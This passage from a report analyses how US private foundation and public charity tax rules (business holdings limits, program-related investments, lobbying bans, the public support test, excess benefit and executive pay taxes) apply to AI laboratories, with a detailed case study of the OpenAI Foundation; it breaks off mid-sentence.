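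Outside shareholders are the main difficulty. The exception ends if they hold any voting shares, including shares that employees get by exercising stock options. The statute mentions only voting stock, so investors could apparently own nonvoting shares. But an amount equal to the company's entire net operating income must go to the foundation, which leaves no ordinary dividend for investors. They could profit only if the share price rose, and it is unclear why buyers would pay more for shares without a claim on those profits. The foundation cannot provide the capital itself by buying new shares, because a purchase would also end the exception.

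An AI company could meet these conditions if it were mature enough to fund itself from revenue and debt, but a developer that needs billions of dollars of risk capital before it has dependable profits realistically could not. The exception suits a business that can grow out of its own earnings, such as a salad dressing company.

### Investing in AI companies

A foundation can own less than 20 percent of a company as an ordinary investment, but section 4944 taxes any investment that puts its charitable work at risk because its managers did not use ordinary business care and prudence. The IRS judges the decision by what the managers could know at the time, so a foundation does not break the rule just because an AI start-up it invested in later fails. It might break the rule if it put half its endowment into one start-up without studying the company's finances. Farella Braun + Martel's *New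 IRS Guidance on Mission-Related Investments* explains that managers may accept a lower expected return for the sake of the mission if they investigate properly.

Program-related investments are a separate category, exempt from the tax on careless investment. A foundation makes them mainly to further its charitable purpose, with no significant aim of making money and no aim of influencing legislation or elections. They can be loans, guarantees or shares in for-profit companies. The IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)* gives an example about a drug company that comes close to an AI laboratory's situation:

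1. A foundation buys shares in a company that can develop a vaccine for a disease that mostly affects poor people in developing countries.
2. Commercial investors would not have funded the work, because the expected return is too low for the risk.
3. The company agrees to sell the vaccine to poor people at a price they can afford, though it may charge others the market rate.
4. It also agrees to publish its results promptly, as far as it can without endangering its patents.

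A foundation could probably buy shares on similar terms in a company developing tools to detect deception in AI models. The company might publish its methods and promise academic researchers free access to the tools, while charging AI developers full price. The foundation would need evidence that ordinary investors were unwilling to fund the work.

Shares in a leading AI developer would be much harder to justify this way. The IRS asks whether people investing only for profit would be likely to accept the same terms, and for a popular AI company they plainly would. Planning to spend the dividends on AI safety does not help. In another IRS example, a foundation invests $100,000 in ordinary shares and uses the dividends for charity. The investment does not qualify because owning the shares does not itself advance the charitable purpose.

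Program-related investments are also exempt from the 20 percent limit, because they are not business holdings under the Code of Federal Regulations. They can count towards the payout requirement, although repayments generally increase the amount due in later years. The IRS does not require a foundation to sell its shares if the company becomes profitable, so a foundation that took control of an AI safety company when nobody else would fund it could keep control after the company succeeded.

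Any later purchase would have to qualify on its own facts, and success would make that difficult. The original investment can also lose its status after a critical change in circumstances, for example if it starts to serve the private purposes of the foundation's managers. The tax on careless investment can then apply from 30 days after the foundation learns of the change.

In 2023 the Astera Institute, a private foundation, joined the chipmaker Nvidia and others in a $200 million funding round for Imbue, a San Francisco company that builds AI agents. Because commercial investors took part, Astera would find it difficult to show that Imbue could not have raised the money from people seeking a profit. The stake is easier to defend as an ordinary investment, in which case the 20 percent limit applies and any shares that Jed McCaleb, Astera's founder, owns count towards it.

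### Lobbying and other barred spending

Public charities may do some lobbying, but a private foundation that lobbies owes tax on whatever it spends. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* applies the same tax to spending on:

- influencing a particular election, and most voter registration drives;
- grants to individuals for travel or study that do not meet certain conditions, which could catch an informal fellowship for AI safety researchers;
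- grants to bodies other than public charities that the foundation does not supervise;
- anything that is not charitable in the first place.

The lobbying ban covers appeals to the public as well as approaches to legislators. Private Foundations' *Taxable Expenditures* describes a case in which the Tax Court taxed a foundation and its founder for radio messages and newspaper advertisements aimed at a state ballot initiative. Voters were acting as the legislature, so the messages counted as direct lobbying. A foundation that paid for advertisements supporting a ballot measure on AI safety would be taxed for the same reason.

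A private foundation can still say a great deal about AI policy. Nonpartisan research is exempt. According to the IRS's *Taxable expenditures*, discussion of broad social and economic problems is also exempt, even with legislators, as long as it does not address the merits of a specific proposal. A foundation could tell a Senate committee that advanced models might help people make biological weapons, but it generally could not urge the committee to pass a particular licensing bill. It could publish a balanced study of that bill. According to the IRS, a foundation may also lobby without limit on its own existence, powers and tax status. It could therefore lobby to change the 20 percent limit, but not to require safety tests for AI models.

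The lobbying ban puts a laboratory with a single donor at a political disadvantage. A private foundation that studies AI risks cannot ask legislators to vote for a safety bill, even though a commercial AI developer can lobby against it as much as it likes. The ban stops rich donors from lobbying with tax-deductible money, but it doesn't restrain the AI companies with the most at stake, because they are not charities.

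### Donor control and mission-bound owners

Congress meant the ownership limit to stop people from keeping control of a business by moving it into a foundation, according to the IRS. Part of the concern was that the charity would have a valuable asset but little money to spend. *Excess Business Holdings* quotes an early explanation that some donors who used a foundation's shares for control were "relatively unconcerned about producing income" for it.

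That concern fits AI companies well. Without the limit, a founder could give 60 percent of a developer to a foundation, choose the foundation's board and go on deciding which models to release. Outside shareholders could not remove the founder, and the company could reinvest all its profits. The founder could call this a safety mission, and outside the foundation, only regulators could do much to test the claim. The self-dealing rule would stop the founder from taking money out, but not from running the company badly.

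Critics reply that the law also rules out a useful kind of owner. A foundation with an independent board might hold an AI company to its safety commitments for decades and block a profitable release it thought dangerous. American law requires such a foundation to sell most of a large stake, usually to people who want a return. Eldar and Orberg, law professors at Berkeley and Copenhagen Business School, contrast this with European countries, including Denmark, where foundations may own companies under public oversight. They want American law to make such ownership easier where the risk of drifting from the mission is relatively low.

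They also find it inconsistent that the United States limits private foundations strictly but lets other nonprofits control businesses "with few safeguards against outside-investor influence". Jones also notes in *Enterprise Foundations* that public charities have more leeway. A charity that barely passes the public support test can own all of an AI company, even if one donor supplies two thirds of the charity's money and dominates its board. But a private foundation is generally limited to 20 percent, even if its only donor died long ago and its directors have no connection to the company.

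The critics are right that the rule is badly aimed. It is meant to prevent donor control, but it depends on where the charity's money came from and applies even after the donor has gone. Still, abolishing it would help founders who want to keep power at least as much as it would help safety. The Newman's Own exception has a better test because it depends on whether the donor and the donor's family have left the business. Congress could keep that requirement and let outside investors receive dividends on nonvoting shares. An AI company could then raise capital while an independent foundation held all the votes, although investors could still exert pressure by refusing to fund the next model.

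## Whether the OpenAI Foundation is, and should be, a public charity

The OpenAI Foundation controls a company worth more than $500 billion. It is exempt from the 20 percent limit on business holdings because it files as a public charity, but this exemption is legal only while the foundation passes a public support test. Congress designed that test for charities with donors, and the foundation received $4,433 in gifts in 2024.

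### What the recapitalisation gave the charity

Until OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, profits for investors in its business were capped, and anything above the cap would have gone to the charity. The new structure has no cap, and the charity holds ordinary shares instead. OpenAI's chair valued those shares, roughly 26 percent of OpenAI Group, at about $130 billion (Taylor 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The charity also gets more shares if the company's value reaches a milestone.

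The charity gave up a claim on enormous profits that might never arrive in exchange for shares it can sell much sooner. It is hard to judge whether that was a fair price, and Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, complain that no independent appraiser confirmed that it was. They belong to a coalition of more than 50 organisations that has pressed regulators over the deal. They think a court or regulator could still order OpenAI to transfer more equity.

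The New York Times obtained the OpenAI Foundation's tax return for 2025, the first since the restructuring. The foundation ended the year with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to the Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring.

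All these values are estimates because OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly (The Fletcher School, *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*). A public listing would give them a market price. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 but had not decided when to list, according to Wehner (2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

The foundation controls the company through its Class N stock, which lets it appoint OpenAI Group's directors and is separate from its 26 percent stake. Aguilar and Bracy note that the foundation could therefore sell the whole stake and still control the board. This separation between its financial stake and its control greatly affects what reclassification would do.

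### Why the name settles nothing

Having the word "Foundation" in its name does not determine whether a nonprofit is a public charity or a private foundation under tax law. The Mozilla Foundation is a public charity, while the Allen Institute for AI has filed as a private foundation. The OpenAI Foundation's status depends on whether it passes the public support test.

The charity received its new name and its huge stake at the same time, and some commentators speculated that it had become a private foundation. Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, concludes that it still qualifies as a public charity, examines what reclassification would mean for it, and criticises some of the rules that now apply to both classes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* also describes it as a public charity with no duty to pay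 out 5 percent a year.

The filings support that conclusion, but they also show how little support the status rests on.

### The return for 2020 to 2024

OpenAI's 2024 return gives these figures:

| | Gifts | Interest and similar income | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $96,633 | $2,758,094 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $8,662 | $11,728 |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $42,874 | $44,485 |
| 2023 | $5,023,159 | $340,089 | $5,363,248 |
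| 2024 | $4,433 | $686,838 | $691,271 |
| Five years | $7,693,730 | $1,175,096 | $8,868,826 |

OpenAI excluded nothing under the 2 percent cap, so all the gifts counted as public support:

```
$7,693,730 / $8,868,826 = 86.75%
```

If the zero is right, no private donor gave more than the cap of $177,377 over the five years. The $5,023,159 received in 2023 must therefore have come from at least 29 private donors, or from sources outside the cap. The return would be consistent with one wealthy person giving the money through a donor-advised fund.

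Suppose instead that one private donor gave the whole amount directly. This is a hypothetical, and nothing in the filings shows that it happened. OpenAI would have had to exclude $4,845,782:

```
public support = $7,693,730 - $4,845,782 = $2,847,948
$2,847,948 / $8,868,826 = 32.1%
```

That is just below one third, so OpenAI would have needed to qualify under the 10 percent facts-and-circumstances test. If another private donor had given all of the gifts from 2020, public support would have been only 4.1 percent, too low even for that test.

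OpenAI's 2023 return shows that it had to complete a schedule of contributors, so at least one donor gave $5,000 or more that year. The names of donors in its filings are confidential.

OpenAI reported public support of 53.64 percent on its 2022 return and 98.78 percent on its 2023 return. Combined with ProPublica's yearly figures, the 2022 percentage implies that OpenAI excluded about $39.8 million from public support for 2018 to 2022. It excluded nothing for 2019 to 2023, although that period included $33.6 million of gifts from 2019. By OpenAI's calculation, then, the private donors who exceeded the cap gave nearly all of the excluded money in 2018, and the 2019 gifts must have come almost entirely from uncapped sources or from many smaller donors.

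The percentage nearly doubled mainly because 2018 dropped out of the calculation, not because OpenAI had attracted many new donors. It received no large gift in three of the four years from 2021 to 2024, and it raised $9,110 in total across those three years.

### The test after 2024

The return for 2025 covers 2021 to 2025, so the gifts from 2020 no longer count. Unless the foundation raised new money in 2025, the gifts from 2023 make up 99.8 percent of what it received in those years.

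The foundation also needed cash, because it began 2025 with about $14 million and awarded about $41 million in grants that year. It may have sold shares, borrowed, or promised grants that it had not yet paid. OpenAI Group may also have given it the money, in which case the cap would apply because the company is a private donor.

The table below shows the difference this could make. The rows for 2025 assume $500,000 of interest that year, and the last row assumes a $30 million gift from OpenAI Group.

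| Period | 2023 gifts count in full | 2023 gifts came from one private donor |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2024 | 86.75% (as filed) | 32.1% |
| 2021–2025, no new gifts | 76.1% | 2.1% |
| 2021–2025, with $30 million from OpenAI Group | 15.7% | 4.0% |

If the foundation failed the public support test for 2025, it would remain a public charity that year, because passing for 2024 protects its status through 2025. If it also failed for 2026, it would become a private foundation from 1 January 2026.

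The shares the OpenAI Foundation received in the recapitalisation probably do not count in the public support calculation, because it exchanged one interest in the business for another, which is not a gift. If the IRS decided that the Foundation had received more than it gave up, part of the difference might count as a gift from a private source, and even 1 percent of the stake would be far larger than every other figure in the calculation. Critics generally argue that the Foundation received too little.

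Selling shares creates a slower problem. Most of the proceeds would be capital gain, which the test ignores, but interest and dividends on them would lower the percentage. Suppose the foundation receives $5 million in gifts every five years, all of it countable, and earns 4 percent on its cash:

| Average cash held | Interest over five years | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $10 million | 33.3% |
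| $225 million | $45 million | 10.0% |
| $500 million | $100 million | 4.8% |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | 0.2% |

A foundation that sold $1 billion of shares every January and spent the money evenly over the year would hold $500 million on average. It would therefore fail the public support test, even though it was giving the money away about as fast as critics could reasonably ask. The assumed $5 million of public support is also generous, because the 2023 gifts drop out of the calculation in the 2028 return, and with gifts at the 2024 level, public support would be close to zero.

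OpenAI Group could have the same effect by paying dividends. A dividend of 0.1 percent on $140 billion of shares would add $140 million a year to total support.

The foundation could avoid this by giving shares directly to other charities, keeping the proceeds in investments that grow without paying income, or finding donors. If it earned $100 million of interest over five years, it would need $50 million in gifts that count as public support to reach one third, but only about $11.1 million to reach 10 percent. Five private donors giving about $2.2 million each would be enough, and they could all be OpenAI employees. Their combined gifts would be less than one hundredth of 1 percent of the foundation's stake. The foundation would then have to convince the IRS that it was publicly supported, which would be hard.

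The exclusion for unusual grants would not help, because it removes gifts from the calculation but not interest. The IRS still allows the exclusion in suitable cases, and Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues PLR Determining Unusual Grant Exclusion for Public Support* (2026) describes a charity that kept its status by excluding one large grant from a foundation. Such a ruling binds the IRS only in its treatment of the charity that requested it. A gift from OpenAI Group would be unlikely to qualify anyway, because the foundation controls the company, which makes it hard to treat the company as a disinterested donor.

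It seems wrong for the classification of a $167 billion charity to depend on whether it keeps its money in a bank account or in shares that pay no dividend. The public support test works tolerably for charities funded by donations, but it measures almost nothing useful about a charity whose wealth comes from its own company.

### What a payout would cost

If the foundation became an ordinary private foundation, it would probably have to pay out about $6.5 billion a year, which is 5 percent of $130 billion. The payout would be about $8.4 billion based on the $167 billion reported for the end of 2025, which includes the share rights, and $10 billion based on $200 billion. By the same rough calculation, the Gates Foundation, with $77.6 billion, would owe about $3.9 billion.

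To meet it, the foundation would have to sell or give away shares worth about 1.3 percent of the company each year. That is a lot for a private company, but demand has been strong. In February 2026, according to The Fletcher School, OpenAI was in talks with SoftBank for $30 billion and stood to get up to $60 billion more from Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft. Those talks were about putting new money into the company, not buying the foundation's existing shares, so they show only that large buyers exist.

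Reclassification would also have smaller drawbacks. If the shares had cost the foundation almost nothing, selling $6.5 billion of them would incur about $90 million in tax on investment income. The foundation would also lose its freedom to lobby, although OpenAI Group could continue lobbying. Donors would lose their better tax treatment, but this would hardly matter because the foundation received only $4,433 in donations in a year.

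### How the law would count the Class N stock

The holdings limit would be far more disruptive than the payout. The limit is 20 percent of a company's votes, which the Treasury's regulation measures by the power to elect directors. In the regulation's example, a foundation that owns 20 percent of a class electing three of a company's eight directors has 7.5 percent of the votes. The OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake therefore doesn't mean that it is only 6 points over the limit.

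The foundation owns all the Class N stock and, according to Not For Private Gain, has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. By that measure it has 100 percent of the votes, even without counting its ordinary shares. Other shareholders may have some say over removing directors, but that would hardly bring its share down near the 20 percent limit.

The higher limit of 35 percent would not apply either, because it requires outsiders to have effective control of the company. IRS wording reproduced on Longterm Wiki defines effective control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, "whether or not actually exercised", so the foundation could not qualify by promising not to interfere with the company's executives.

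These are its main options, assuming that its insiders have no votes:

| Arrangement | Share of the company's value | Share of votes for directors | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 26% | 100% | No |
| Give up Class N, so that ordinary shares elect the board | 26% | 26% | No |
| Give up Class N and sell 6 points of ordinary shares | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Keep Class N for one fifth of the board and make its ordinary shares nonvoting | 26% | 20% | Yes |

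If reclassified, the foundation would therefore lose its control but not necessarily its money. Under the third arrangement, it would sell shares worth about $30 billion at the October 2025 valuation and keep the proceeds, while under the fourth it would keep every share. In both cases, it could no longer choose most of the directors.

Votes held by directors, large donors or their families would reduce the allowance further. An important uncertainty is whether Microsoft, which holds about 27 percent of OpenAI Group, is a large enough donor to count as an insider. The computing discount it gave OpenAI in 2016 probably does not make it one. If it did, and ordinary shares elected the board, Microsoft's votes alone would exceed 20 percent, and the foundation could keep only the 2 percent that the law allows regardless of how much insiders hold.

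The size of the penalty the foundation would face for refusing to comply is unclear, because the tax is a percentage of the value of the excess holding and nobody has priced the Class N stock. Control of a company worth $500 billion might command a huge premium. But if the stock has no claim on profits and the foundation cannot freely sell it, an appraiser could argue that it is worth very little.

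The foundation's best defence would be the exemption for functionally related businesses, because the company's legal mission is identical to its own. The argument looks weak because the company has about $50 billion in annualised revenue, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and outside investors own most of its shares. If the argument succeeded, it would also exclude the stake from the 5 percent payout calculation, since the rules treat an interest in a functionally related business as already in charitable use. The classification critics want would then not require the payout they seek from that stake.

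The Newman's Own exception would not help a company with so many outside investors.

### The grants so far

The charity's grants were small for years. It gave $363,333 in 2022, $2.6 million in 2023 and $7.6 million in 2024, when the recipients included projects on AI alignment and safety. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for 208 American nonprofits, an average of about $195,000 each. The work included AI literacy, technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). These may be excellent causes, but most have little to do with making advanced AI safe.

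The foundation plans to spend much more in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the plans cover the life sciences and protection against AI risks such as biological threats. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

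The grants are still small relative to the foundation's wealth. The 2025 total was about 0.02 percent of its year-end holdings, and $1 billion is about 0.6 percent. When OpenAI announced the recapitalisation, it said the foundation would initially focus on a $25 billion commitment to health and to technical work on AI resilience, but it gave no timetable. Meeting that commitment would take 25 years at $1 billion a year, or under four years at $6.5 billion a year.

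### Whether it should have to pay out more

OpenAI's own beliefs give critics of the slow pace a strong argument. Not For Private Gain notes that Sam Altman expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system that he would call artificial general intelligence. If the next few years matter most for AI safety, money the foundation spends in the 2040s will come too late for much of its purpose. The group also points out that the foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September.

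There are reasons for some delay. A charity that had one employee in 2024 cannot spend $6.5 billion well the next year, and a legal minimum on spending might push it to fund large, safe institutions that would have found money anyway. Waiting has also been profitable so far, since the stake gained roughly $30 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But that argument could justify waiting forever, and a charity with nearly all its wealth in one company is taking a serious risk, especially as OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow between September and November.

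The concentration also gives the foundation a financial reason not to halt a dangerous model. If doing so cut OpenAI Group's value by 1 percent, the foundation would lose at least $1.3 billion, more than it planned to give away in all of 2026. It also has share rights that reward a higher valuation. The foundation's safety committee has used its power, formally asking for two delays to model releases, but using it again would be easier if the foundation's grants depended less on the share price. Selling shares steadily would reduce that dependence without weakening the foundation's control, which comes from its separate Class N stock.

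A payout duty would not guarantee better grants. A private foundation can generally meet it by moving money to a donor-advised fund, where it may sit for years. The duty also does not address whether a grant serves the charity or the company. Not For Private Gain gives the example of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. The OpenAI Foundation joined as a founding partner, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the foundation's money saved the company an expense.

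In substance, the OpenAI Foundation closely resembles the foundations Congress worried about in 1969, because it controls a business, has almost no public donors and has paid out very little. The main difference is that no donor or family controls it. Full private foundation status would still be a bad remedy. It would require a payout the foundation can afford, but it would also take away the power to appoint directors, the part of the structure that can stop a model from being released. Outside investors would probably gain most of that power.

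Congress could require the payout without the holdings limit. As a precedent, some public charities known as supporting organisations must distribute a minimum amount each year, and some of these must also obey the limit on business holdings. The law therefore already applies individual foundation rules to public charities that lack ordinary public support. A similar rule could cover any public charity with a very large endowment and few donors. The required payout could perhaps start at 1 or 2 percent and rise to 5 percent once the shares the charity holds are listed.

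In 2025, the attorneys general could have asked the foundation to commit to a minimum level of grants. They secured 20 concessions on matters such as control and safety oversight, but none in Not For Private Gain's point-by-point account sets such a minimum. For now, the foundation's directors decide how quickly to spend its money, and nearly all of them also sit on the board of the company whose shares the foundation would have to sell to fund its grants.

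## Pay, equity and deals with insiders

The OpenAI Foundation's status as a public charity also determines how its directors and officers may deal with it. A private foundation can do almost no business with insiders beyond paying them reasonable salaries. A public charity may buy from, sell to and lend to insiders, as long as it gets fair value. Fair value is hard to determine in AI, where some researchers earn millions and the price of a company can change greatly within months.

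### The ban on inurement and the penalty of 1996

The ban on private inurement dates from 1909. *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) quotes the IRS as saying that any amount of inurement is grounds for revoking a charity's exemption. The statute mentions only "net earnings", but courts and the IRS have also applied it to cheap loans, excessive rent, unreasonable pay and personal use of a charity's assets.

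Revoking a charity's tax exemption over an insider deal hurts the charity and the people it serves more than the insider who took the money. In 1993 the head of the IRS told Congress that the agency needed a milder penalty. Three years later Congress added section 4958, which taxes the insider on excess benefit transactions, deals in which a public charity gives an insider more than it receives.

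The IRS can also revoke the charity's exemption. Under its staff manual, *7.27.30 Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, examiners compare the size of the deal with the charity's ordinary work and consider whether the deal was a single lapse, whether the charity had safeguards, and whether the insider has repaid the money. Repayment after the IRS discovers the deal is never enough by itself to save the exemption. Even so, a laboratory that overpaid one executive but otherwise did real research would probably keep its status.

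### Who counts as an insider

Section 4958 automatically treats a charity's voting directors, chief executive, treasurer and holders of similar posts as disqualified persons. Anyone else qualifies if the facts show that they have substantial influence over the charity. Close relatives count too, as do companies in which insiders hold more than 35 percent. Influence at any time in the previous five years is enough, so a director cannot avoid the rules by resigning just before buying the laboratory's models at a low price.

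A research director who controls half of a laboratory's budget would probably count as a disqualified person under section 4958, but a scientist who manages nobody might not, even if paid more than the chief executive. If the scientist is not a disqualified person, section 4958 would not tax any overpayment, though it could still be an impermissible private benefit.

A large gift to an ordinary public charity can be evidence of influence, but it does not automatically make the donor an insider. The rules are much stricter for supporting organisations, such as the Future of Life Institute. If a supporting organisation pays a substantial contributor anything, the whole payment counts as excess benefit, however good the work. Suppose the institute paid Vitalik Buterin, who made a huge gift to it in 2021, a fair fee of $200,000 for advice. Buterin would probably owe $50,000 in tax and have to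 return the entire fee.

### An overpaid research director

Suppose a laboratory pays its research director, who is an insider, $3 million in one year, but evidence of comparable pay supports only $2 million. The excess benefit is $1 million.

| Payment | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First tax, 25 percent of the excess | Research director | $250,000 |
| Repayment to the laboratory | Research director | $1,000,000 plus interest |
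| Second tax, 200 percent, if the director does not repay in time | Research director | $2,000,000 |
| Tax on managers who knowingly approved the pay | Those managers together | $20,000 |

A research director who promptly repays the $1 million excess also owes $250,000 in tax, for a total of $1.25 million plus interest. One who refuses owes $2.25 million in tax, and the laboratory could still sue for its money. If the director repaid only $600,000, the second tax on the remaining $400,000 would be $800,000, ignoring interest. Adler & Colvin's *Excess Benefit Transactions* (2017) gives a smaller example with the same proportions, in which a $50,000 overpayment leads to a first tax of $12,500.

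The insider has to repay in cash, so a promise to pay later is not enough. The IRS may cancel the first tax if the insider had reasonable cause and has repaid, but it cannot do this for an insider who breaks the self-dealing rule at a private foundation.

The managers' tax is 10 percent of the excess, or $100,000 here, but the law caps their combined tax at $20,000 per transaction. Directors who stay silent when they have a duty to object can owe the tax, while those who oppose the deal do not. The IRS has to prove that the managers knew the benefit was excessive, and a reasoned written opinion from a lawyer usually protects them, even if the lawyer works for the laboratory. The tax is therefore a weak deterrent for a board that wants to please a powerful founder.

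### How a board can justify the same salary

A charity can make it much harder for the IRS to challenge a deal by following three steps in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019):

1. People with no conflict of interest approve the deal in advance.
2. They rely on suitable evidence of what comparable work or property is worth.
3. They record the terms, the evidence and their votes by their next meeting or within 60 days, whichever is later.

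The law then presumes that the pay is reasonable or the price fair. The IRS can rebut this presumption only with evidence strong enough to undermine the board's comparison. For a fixed salary, it has to use the facts from when the parties signed the contract. A charity that skips the steps loses this protection, but its pay may still be reasonable.

The evidence can include what businesses pay for similar work, which is why very high salaries can be lawful. Suppose the research director had a written offer from an AI company of $800,000 in salary and $2.2 million a year in shares. The board could compare total pay and approve $3 million in cash. The excess benefit would then probably be zero, even though the salary is the same as before.

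This argument has limits. In one of the regulation's examples, a university bases its president's pay on a national survey that does not separate large universities from small ones, and the survey is inadequate evidence. Likewise, a laboratory with fifty staff could not rely on a survey that groups together every AI research director in the country. The IRS might also object that a giant company is not a similar institution, or that shares an employee cannot sell are worth less than their stated value. Even so, a genuine offer to the person concerned is better evidence than most charities have.

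Section 4958 does not apply to the fixed payments in a person's first contract with a charity, whatever their size, if that person had no influence over the charity before signing. The rationale is that an outsider has to bargain with the board at arm's length. IRS's *Initial contract exception* explains that a renewal, or a more than incidental change in the pay, counts as a new contract and can end the protection. A laboratory could therefore give an outside recruit a very generous signing bonus, but would need evidence of market pay when the contract came up for renewal. A founder who already runs the laboratory cannot use the exception.

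A charity still cannot offer its own shares, because it has none. It can pay a bonus, and the presumption can cover a discretionary bonus in advance if the contract caps total pay at a reasonable level. Paying a percentage of the charity's profits would look much more like the inurement that the law forbids. The Treasury set aside a section of its regulations for pay that depends on a charity's revenue, but the section is blank in the 2019 edition.

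### What OpenAI paid its researchers

OpenAI's early returns show that a charity could pay very large salaries. ProPublica lists these amounts for Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the research director, and for the next best-paid researcher:

| Year | Sutskever, from the charity | Sutskever, from related companies | Next researcher, from the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,900,000 | $0 | Ian Goodfellow, $808,243 |
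| 2017 | $748,908 | $0 | John Schulman, $718,728 |

Sutskever's pay fell to $175,000 in 2018, when Schulman was the highest-paid person listed, at $541,667. The 2016 figures include signing bonuses, according to The Independent, and Goodfellow joined only in March of that year. Sutskever's pay was 17 percent of OpenAI's spending in 2016. He, Goodfellow and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel together received nearly half of the $6.65 million the charity paid in salaries.

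Even these salaries were apparently below the market. Teslarati quotes Sutskever saying he "turned down offers for multiple times the dollar amount" that he accepted. If OpenAI's board had such offers in writing, it had strong evidence that $1.9 million was reasonable. His choice also suggests that some leading researchers would take less money to work for a charity, at least while the field was smaller and the pay gap was tolerable.

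The problem was more about money than law. Paying twenty researchers $3 million a year each would have cost OpenAI $60 million a year, before any spending on computing. That is more than all the gifts it received in 2018. A company can give staff shares in its future value without having the cash today.

### Equity after 2019

When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, Sutskever and Greg Brockman said the new structure would raise capital and "attract employees with startup-like equity", in an announcement quoted by Aprill and colleagues. Given the cost of computing, raising capital may have mattered more than staff pay.

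Payroll moved quickly out of the charity. In 2019 the charity paid Sutskever $29,167 and related companies paid him $234,274. From 2020 the charity paid him nothing. By 2024 it had one employee, who was both treasurer and secretary and received $12,933 from it for part of his time.

This made pay at OpenAI much less visible. The 2018 return lists ordinary research staff and senior managers, including Dario Amodei, who earned $384,167 and later co-founded Anthropic. The 2024 return lists only current and former directors and officers, and their salaries are a poor guide to what they might earn. It shows that Sam Altman received $65,638 in pay from related companies. Fortune (2024) noted that the previous year's return left out any equity-based pay, so some executives' total pay could have been much higher.

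According to OpenAI, three people on the 2024 list took part in an equity plan that granted "profits interests", rights to a share of a business's future profits. The return does not name them. Under an IRS convention, these rights had a liquidation value of zero when OpenAI granted them, because a sale of the business at its value then would have paid the holders nothing. The rights could still become very valuable if the company grew.

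Section 4958 still applies when an insider is paid through a company, since it also covers benefits that a charity provides through an entity it controls. But equity can make someone rich without breaking the rule. If a contract promises an executive a fixed number of units that are fairly worth $1 million at signing, and they are worth $50 million when the executive fully owns them, the IRS would probably have to judge the grant by its value at signing, even though any board would struggle to defend a $50 million salary for the same work.

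Equity also gives staff a personal reason to oppose safety decisions that reduce the company's value. When the charity's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless he returned. Aprill and colleagues thought the protest would have meant more if the employees had not stood to gain from a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. Many may simply have trusted Altman or disliked how the board behaved. Still, employees on fixed salaries would have had less to lose from his dismissal, which is a safety advantage of a charity that cannot issue shares.

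### Fees for OpenAI's directors

OpenAI's outside directors now receive fees too. In 2024, related companies paid most of them between $127,500 and $143,702 for an average of five hours of work a week. At those hours, a fee of $140,000 is about $538 an hour. The 2023 return lists no pay for any outside director.

The fees may well be reasonable for the board of an enterprise this large, but the three-step presumption would be hard to use. Directors have a conflict of interest over their own fees, and approving one another's fees does not remove it. Altman could not approve them either, because the directors approve his pay. OpenAI would need someone outside this group to make the decision, or it would have to defend the fees as reasonable without the presumption.

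### The tax on pay above $1 million

Section 4960 taxes high pay even when it is reasonable. The employer owes 21 percent of a covered employee's pay above $1 million in a year, and the tax also applies to certain large severance payments. In the earlier example, the laboratory would owe $420,000 on the $3 million salary. If it had paid the justified $2 million, it would still owe $210,000. The tax did not exist when OpenAI paid Sutskever $1.9 million. At the present rate, OpenAI would owe $189,000 on that salary.

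Until the end of 2025, the tax covered only a charity's five best-paid employees each year and anyone who had been in that group at any time since 2017. The 2025 tax law extended it to all employees for tax years that begin after 2025. A new laboratory that pays twenty researchers $1.5 million each would have owed $525,000 in its first year under the old rule, but owes $2.1 million under the new one.

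With the tax, a researcher paid $2 million costs a charity $2.21 million. Congress modelled the tax on a rule that stops certain companies from deducting executive pay above a limit, so charities are at less of a disadvantage to those companies than they appear to be. But that rule covers only a limited group of senior people, while charities now pay the tax for ordinary researchers too.

The tax makes no difference to most nonprofit laboratories. At METR, a single salary of $1.5 million would equal 11 percent of 2024 revenue. The tax matters to a laboratory as large as the Allen Institute for AI if it tries to match company pay in cash.

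Pay from a related company counts too. Suppose a charity pays its president $200,000 and a company it controls pays the same person $1.8 million. Total pay is $2 million and the tax is $210,000. The employers split the tax in proportion to what they pay, so the company owes $189,000 and the charity $21,000.

In its *Notice of Intent to Issue Regulations Under Section 4960* (2026), the IRS says it plans to keep two exceptions for people who work for both a charity and a related company. One is for people who spend very little of their working time on the charity, which the advisory firm Rehmann describes as under 10 percent. The other is for people whose pay does not come from the charity's funds. This second exception suits a company that lends staff to its own corporate foundation, but it probably would not help OpenAI, where the charity controls the company that pays.

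For OpenAI's staff, the result depends on their history with the charity:

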